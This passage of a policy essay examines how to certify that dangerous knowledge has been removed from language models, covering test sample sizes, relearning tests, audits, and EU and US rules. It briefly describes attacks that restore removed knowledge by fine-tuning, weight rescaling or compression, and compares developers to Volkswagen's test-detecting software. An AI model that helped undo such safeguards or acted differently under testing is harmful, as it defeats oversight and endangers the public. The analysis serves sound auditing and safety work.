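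The certifier needs both models, the forgotten data, some of the retained data and a view of the internal representations, but not the weights or the training log. This is much less than full access, but for dangerous knowledge it would mean giving the certifier the dangerous documents. The certifier must also be sure that the system displays the representations accurately and that the developer will release the same model it submitted.

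Zhou and colleagues tested only image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and they leave models that generate text or images to future work. Extending their work to language models could be difficult. The unlearning method RMU, for example, disrupts a model's internal activity, so it might well pass a test for disruption, even though relearning can recover much of the knowledge. A developer that filters its training data has no "before" model for comparison, unless it also trains one on the unfiltered data.

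### Removing a record and removing a capability

The impossibility result of Thudi and colleagues concerns individual pieces of training data. They were writing about privacy law, which in the European Union gives people a right to have their data erased. A government worried about biological weapons instead wants to know whether the model can help someone make one.

Suppose two models have exactly the same weights, but only one learned from a particular patient's record. They will respond identically to every question under the same conditions, so no test of their responses can show which one learned from the record. But if one can explain how to make a pathogen more lethal, so can the other, because a capability depends on the weights and how people use them, not on where the weights came from. The impossibility result therefore does not prevent a certifier from testing for a dangerous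 capability.

A developer could also achieve one kind of removal without the other. Deleting one virologist's papers would not remove facts that the model also learned from other authors, and removing a dangerous ability could leave some harmless passages from the papers in the model. A valid proof that a list of documents had been removed would be the right evidence for the virologist who wanted them deleted, but it would be weak evidence to the government that the dangerous ability was gone.

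A whole subject should also leave a larger trace than a single record. Zhou and colleagues' accuracy figures fit this, since their method did better on whole classes than on individual images. So for dangerous knowledge, the advocates of testing have a stronger case than Thudi's result might suggest, but the number and choice of tests limit it.

### How much can 300 questions show?

Suppose a tester asks a model 300 randomly chosen questions about a banned subject and never gets a dangerous answer. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, the tester can conclude only that the model gives dangerous answers to no more than about 1% of such questions. A model with a 1% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of giving 300 safe answers in a row (0.99³⁰⁰).

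The general rule is that *n* questions without a failure rule out, at that confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*:

| Questions without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for an ordinary fault, but a malicious user can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. They would also reword the request after each failure, which could raise the odds further.

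Multiple-choice exams are less sensitive, because a model that knows nothing will still get some answers right. On 300 questions with four choices each, guessing gives 75 correct answers on average, and anything up to 87 is within the normal range. A model that knew one answer in 20 and guessed the rest would average about 86, so its score would fall within that range more than half the time.

These calculations apply only to the kind of question the tester sampled. A clean result on 300 English exam questions gives no statistical limit on failures in Russian, in long conversations or after further training. Asking 30,000 English questions would not change that, just as more tests for the usual impurities would not have found NDMA in valsartan.

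This is where an accurate process record can help. If the record shows that a filter worked only on English text, the tester knows to ask questions in other languages. Suppose the banned subject has 20 areas and the filter failed in one of them. The model now gives dangerous answers to 2% of questions in that area and to none in the others. The tester can ask 300 questions in total:

| How the tester divides the questions | Questions in the faulty area | Chance of missing the fault |
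|---|---|---|
| Equally among all 20 areas | 15 | 74% |
| 200 in the faulty area, which the record identifies, and 100 in the others | 200 | 2% |
| 200 in a sound area, which the record wrongly identifies as faulty, and 100 in the others | About 5 | 90% |

A tester with an accurate record is far more likely to find the fault with the same number of questions, but one who trusts a false record does worse than a tester with no record.

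## Which rules for certifying knowledge removal do the cases support?

A certifier of knowledge removal needs both the developer's records and its own tests of the model, but either can be misleading. The cases support seven rules for reducing that risk.

| Rule | Evidence for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Get key evidence at its source | Two Philippine banks exposed Wirecard by checking whether they had its accounts | Access to confidential data |
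| Test the released model as well as reading the file | Unlearning carried out as documented left most of the knowledge in Llama 3 | Computing time and scarce specialists |
| Let the certifier choose the tests and keep some secret | Volkswagen's software recognised the official test | Developers cannot repeat a secret test, so they find faults harder to fix |
| Reopen the assessment when the design changes | Boeing made MCAS more powerful without updating its safety assessment | Repeated reviews and slower releases |
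| Have someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor | The new scheme in Gujarat removed about 80% of false reports of compliance | A public fund, and auditors who know the developer less well |
| Protect staff who report problems | FDA inspectors found Ranbaxy's violations after a former employee told them where to look | Time spent on mistaken reports |
| State on the certificate what nobody examined | KPMG reported that it lacked evidence for Wirecard's cash, while EY accepted a substitute | A less impressive certificate |

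Getting evidence at its source is harder for training data than for cash, but there are partial substitutes. Before training starts, the developer can give the certifier digital fingerprints (hashes) of its datasets, which would reveal any later changes to the files. If the developer rents computers, the cloud company can confirm when the training ran. Neither proves which data the model learned from, but a dishonest developer would have to plan its deception before training. Germer (2026) argues more generally, in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

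Certifiers should review the process documentation as well as test the product, because a passed test may create false confidence, as it did with the valsartan tablets. The tests have to cover every released version of the model, because compression can bring back knowledge that seemed to be gone.

Secret tests can be unfair to a developer, which cannot prepare for a standard it has not seen. The certifier can avoid this by publishing the standard, the types of test and the pass mark, and withholding only the questions. Examiners often publish old questions so that others can judge their quality. But questions about weapons may have to stay secret, so a second body should review them.

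Someone has to decide which changes require reassessment. Boeing made that decision for MCAS. A fixed list of such changes would leave less to the developer's judgment and could include further training, compression and publication of the weights. The list would also cover trivial updates. For these, the certifier could repeat a short set of tests and do a full assessment only if the results had changed.

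The rule on choosing and paying auditors has the best experimental support, although the Gujarat researchers tested four changes together. But independence is not enough. Boeing did not choose the FAA, and Wirecard did not choose BaFin, yet both regulators missed the problems. Few organisations can audit an advanced AI model, so a random draw might have only a handful of candidates to pick from, all hoping for other work from the same developers.

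The evidence for protecting staff who report problems is weaker, because it consists of individual stories. Protection also achieves little if nobody acts on the report, as Sherron Watkins found at Enron. Staff should therefore be able to take concerns directly to the certifier. At Boeing, an authorised representative raised the right concerns about MCAS, but those concerns did not reach the FAA.

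A list of limitations may protect the certifier more than the public. ISO warns that an ISO 9001 certificate does not cover the product, but few customers are likely to read the warning. The limitations should therefore appear next to the conclusion, in words a customer or minister can understand.

### A worked certificate

In this invented example, a developer wants to publish a language model's weights with a certificate that the model lacks knowledge of a dangerous area of virology. The developer filtered a billion training documents and says the filter caught 95% of those on the subject.

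The file would contain:

- a definition of the subject, divided into 20 areas;
- the filter, with its error rates for each language and document format;
- an inventory of the data from every stage of training, with fingerprints submitted beforehand;
- a training log, with copies of the weights saved at regular intervals;
- a fingerprint of each version for release, including compressed ones.

The auditor would rerun three of the developer's claims:

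| Claim | Check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The filter catches 95% of documents on the subject | Run it on 1,000 documents that the auditor collected, including scans and other languages | It may miss types of document the auditor did not think of |
| The filter screened all the data | Run it again on 300 documents from each source in the final training data | The inventory may omit a source |
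| The model learned from these data | Repeat randomly chosen steps in the training log | The log may be forged |

A sample of 300 is enough for the second check because the filter sometimes flags harmless documents. Suppose it flags 1% of them. If the developer screened a source and removed everything the filter flagged, running the filter again will flag nothing. If the source skipped the filter, about 1% of its documents will be flagged, and a sample of 300 will contain at least one of these about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Looking for banned documents by reading would take a far larger sample.

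The model would then face four tests:

1. The auditor asks 3,000 questions that require written answers, with extra questions in areas where the filter performed badly.
2. The auditor runs a relearning test on facts about the subject, with invented facts as a control.
3. A separate team receives the weights and the removed documents and tries to restore the knowledge as cheaply as possible. It also tries rescaling the weights, which made the Deep Ignorance models learn faster.
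4. The auditor repeats the questions on the compressed versions.

Suppose the model answers none of the 3,000 questions correctly, before or after compression. In the relearning test, it correctly answers 31% of 600 multiple-choice questions about real facts and 29% of 600 about invented facts. The two-point difference could be chance, but at 95% confidence the true difference could be as large as seven points. Since the model would guess 29% of the answers correctly without knowing any of the facts, knowing 10% of them would raise its score by about seven points (0.10 × 0.71). The test therefore cannot rule out that the model knows one fact in ten.

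If the relearning test required written answers and the model got none of 600 right, the limit would fall to about 0.5%. But experts would have to mark the answers, which would cost more.

Finally, suppose the separate team restores the knowledge with $400 of computing. The results would justify a certificate like this:

> The certifier tested the listed full-precision and 4-bit versions in November 2026. They answered none of 3,000 questions about the 20 listed areas of virology. A relearning test found no clear sign of residual knowledge, but the model may know up to about one in ten of the facts tested. A team that had the removed documents restored the knowledge with $400 of computing. The certifier tested only in English, Chinese and Russian. It did not test whether the model can use dangerous documents that a user supplies, and it could not prove that the developer trained the model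 only on the data in the inventory. This certificate does not cover modified copies.

The model does not show the dangerous knowledge and probably lacks most of it, but anyone with the right documents can restore it cheaply, so it would be misleading to say that the knowledge "has been removed". A government could reasonably object to publishing these weights because of the $400 figure alone. The same results would be much more reassuring if the model stayed on the developer's servers and users could not retrain it.

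### How far does the comparison hold?

Unlike aircraft or implants, all copies of a given model version are identical. An auditor does not have to worry about bad batches and can check a copy's fingerprint in seconds. The auditor can also retrain one copy as a test and keep the original intact. The drug industry turned to process evidence partly because it could not test every bottle, and that reason does not apply to models.

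An auditor still has to sample, because there are too many possible questions, languages and ways of retraining to test them all. A fault in the certified version is also present in every copy, as MCAS was on every MAX. The authorities could ground the MAX, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so checks before release matter more than they do for most products.

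A malicious user may spend weeks trying to restore a model's dangerous knowledge, whereas patients do not try to rupture their implants. The auditor therefore also has to estimate how much time and computing an attack would take. A certificate may become outdated even if the model stays the same, because attackers find better methods and computing gets cheaper. The possibility of attack strengthens the case against relying on the developer's file, because the file describes the developer's work but does not show whether others can undo it.

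The comparison with AI is weaker because there is no agreed measure of a model's knowledge. Volkswagen's cars had to meet a limit in grams per kilometre, and Wirecard's cash was either in the bank or not. Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulators have the best reason to rely on a firm's own management when results are hard to measure. A certifier of knowledge removal cannot simply replace the documentation with a test, as it might for a baby walker. But without some measure of the result, it also cannot tell whether a documented filter is adequate.

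Testing for removed knowledge, unlike testing an implant, can create the danger it is meant to detect. An auditor needs questions about the banned subject and perhaps the removed documents, and a successful attack produces a model that has the knowledge. A certifier could use harmless biology as a stand-in, as Deep Ignorance did, but the filter might work better on the stand-in than on the real subject. A certifier that tests on the real subject needs a secure laboratory, strict limits on staff and a plan for destroying the retrained models. Fewer organisations could then repeat the tests, and outsiders would have to trust those that did. This is the best argument for giving the most sensitive work to a government body rather than to competing private auditors.

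### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for AI systems in listed high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models, which include most large language models. Its certification routes are part of the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Article 43* describes these routes, in a version that predates the 2026 amendments. For most of the listed uses, providers assess themselves under "internal control". For biometric systems, providers that have fully applied official standards can choose between internal control and an outside assessor, called a notified body. Other providers of biometric systems must use a notified body.

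The provider can pick any notified body, as PIP could, unless the system is a biometric one meant for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. In that case, a public authority does the assessment instead. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the system continues to learn after release and the provider planned and documented the change in advance.

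Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body starts with the provider's quality system and technical documents. It can get full access to the training data where relevant. TÜV Rheinland would have had to look beyond the design dossier to get anything equivalent at PIP. The notified body can also demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. But it gets access to the trained model only if every other reasonable way of verifying compliance has failed. This order would be a mistake for knowledge removal, because the documents can be accurate and complete while the knowledge remains in the model.

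The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products already covered by certain other EU laws from 2 August 2028. So there will be no early evidence of how well the notified bodies perform.

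The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments. Developers can follow the code or show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls took effect on 2 August 2026.

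The code requires more product evidence than internal control does. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent external evaluators must test the model unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to a model already shown to comply. The second exemption avoids repeated work, but it carries a risk seen with the 737 MAX, which Boeing certified as an amendment to an older aircraft. Similar benchmark scores would not show whether a new model had learned from a dataset the filter missed.

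### Audits in the United States

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies mainly on developers publishing evidence about their processes. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets risk thresholds, reduces risks and uses outside assessors (Mayer Brown, 2025). It must review the framework every year. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore comply while doing little to remove dangerous knowledge, as long as it reported this accurately.

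An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, when there might be enough auditors, according to another California Assembly analysis. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

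The audits are limited in scope, however. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, yearly audits start in 2028 and cover the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act's transparency and framework requirements. The auditor does not have to test a model. A developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could therefore pass, much as the MAX passed after Boeing and the FAA followed the certification process.

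The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. These safeguards are useful, but an auditor can still hope to be hired again. The Gujarat scheme removed that incentive by assigning auditors at random. The developer can also forbid copying and require the auditor to read files on the developer's premises. Those restrictions make sense for dangerous material, but the investigators who read EY's Wirecard files under similar conditions could not check that the files were complete. The Act does better on whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Act provides confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns.

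Other states are preparing for audits. In 2026 California created a registry of AI auditors and began a process to set standards for them, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A New York State Senate bill covers verifiers that a developer hires to check its compliance with its own framework.

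The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further for the biggest companies. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they complied with their own frameworks. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier, who would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. The verifier's review would address the weakness in the early meat inspections, where officials could check only whether a plant followed its plan.

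Several provisions match the rules above:

- The verifier must describe any limits on its access and methods.
- It sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time.
- The government can order another assessment to reproduce the findings, or after a substantial modification, which can include publishing the weights or allowing users to fine-tune the model.
- A verifier can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards that it did not report.

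But the developer still hires the verifier. The bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Immunity may attract firms to a small and risky market, but it would prevent the kind of negligence claim that French patients brought against TÜV Rheinland. Keeping verifiers careful would then depend largely on the threat of losing their licences.

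None of this would certify that knowledge had been removed. The bill concerns catastrophic risk and excludes information publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form. A model could therefore retain a good deal of published virology without failing the test.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements, including Illinois's, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes another federal draft that would also require licensed organisations to audit large developers twice a year.

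Outside government, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The first level gives auditors limited access and resembles existing outside testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this level as a baseline for advanced AI and argues that audits should also cover internal use of models, security and how a company makes safety decisions. Stating the level on a certificate would show customers how thoroughly the auditor had checked, which the Wirecard and PIP certificates did not.

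### The case for process-based rules

Supporters of process-based rules argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to prescribe particular tests or safeguards. For this reason, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. A test written into law could be out of date within a year, and developers would learn to pass it, as Volkswagen did when it sold cars that met emissions limits in the test but not on the road.

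Developers also know their own systems best. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. It is meant to help policymakers avoid acting before they understand the risks or waiting until harm occurs. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. That is true because an auditor who visits once a year cannot supervise every training run, but the industry has an interest in keeping outside checks supplementary.

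The strongest argument for process evidence is that product tests are unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want measured. A law requiring every model to pass a knowledge-removal test would depend on a measure that researchers still dispute.

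These are good reasons not to fix the tests in legislation, but they do not justify certifying a model on the developer's file alone. A law can require a competent auditor to test the released model and let the auditor choose the tests. The same uncertainty affects the developer's internal tests, which provide much of the evidence in its file. If outside evaluators cannot yet measure removal reliably, a developer's claim to have achieved it deserves no more confidence than their results.
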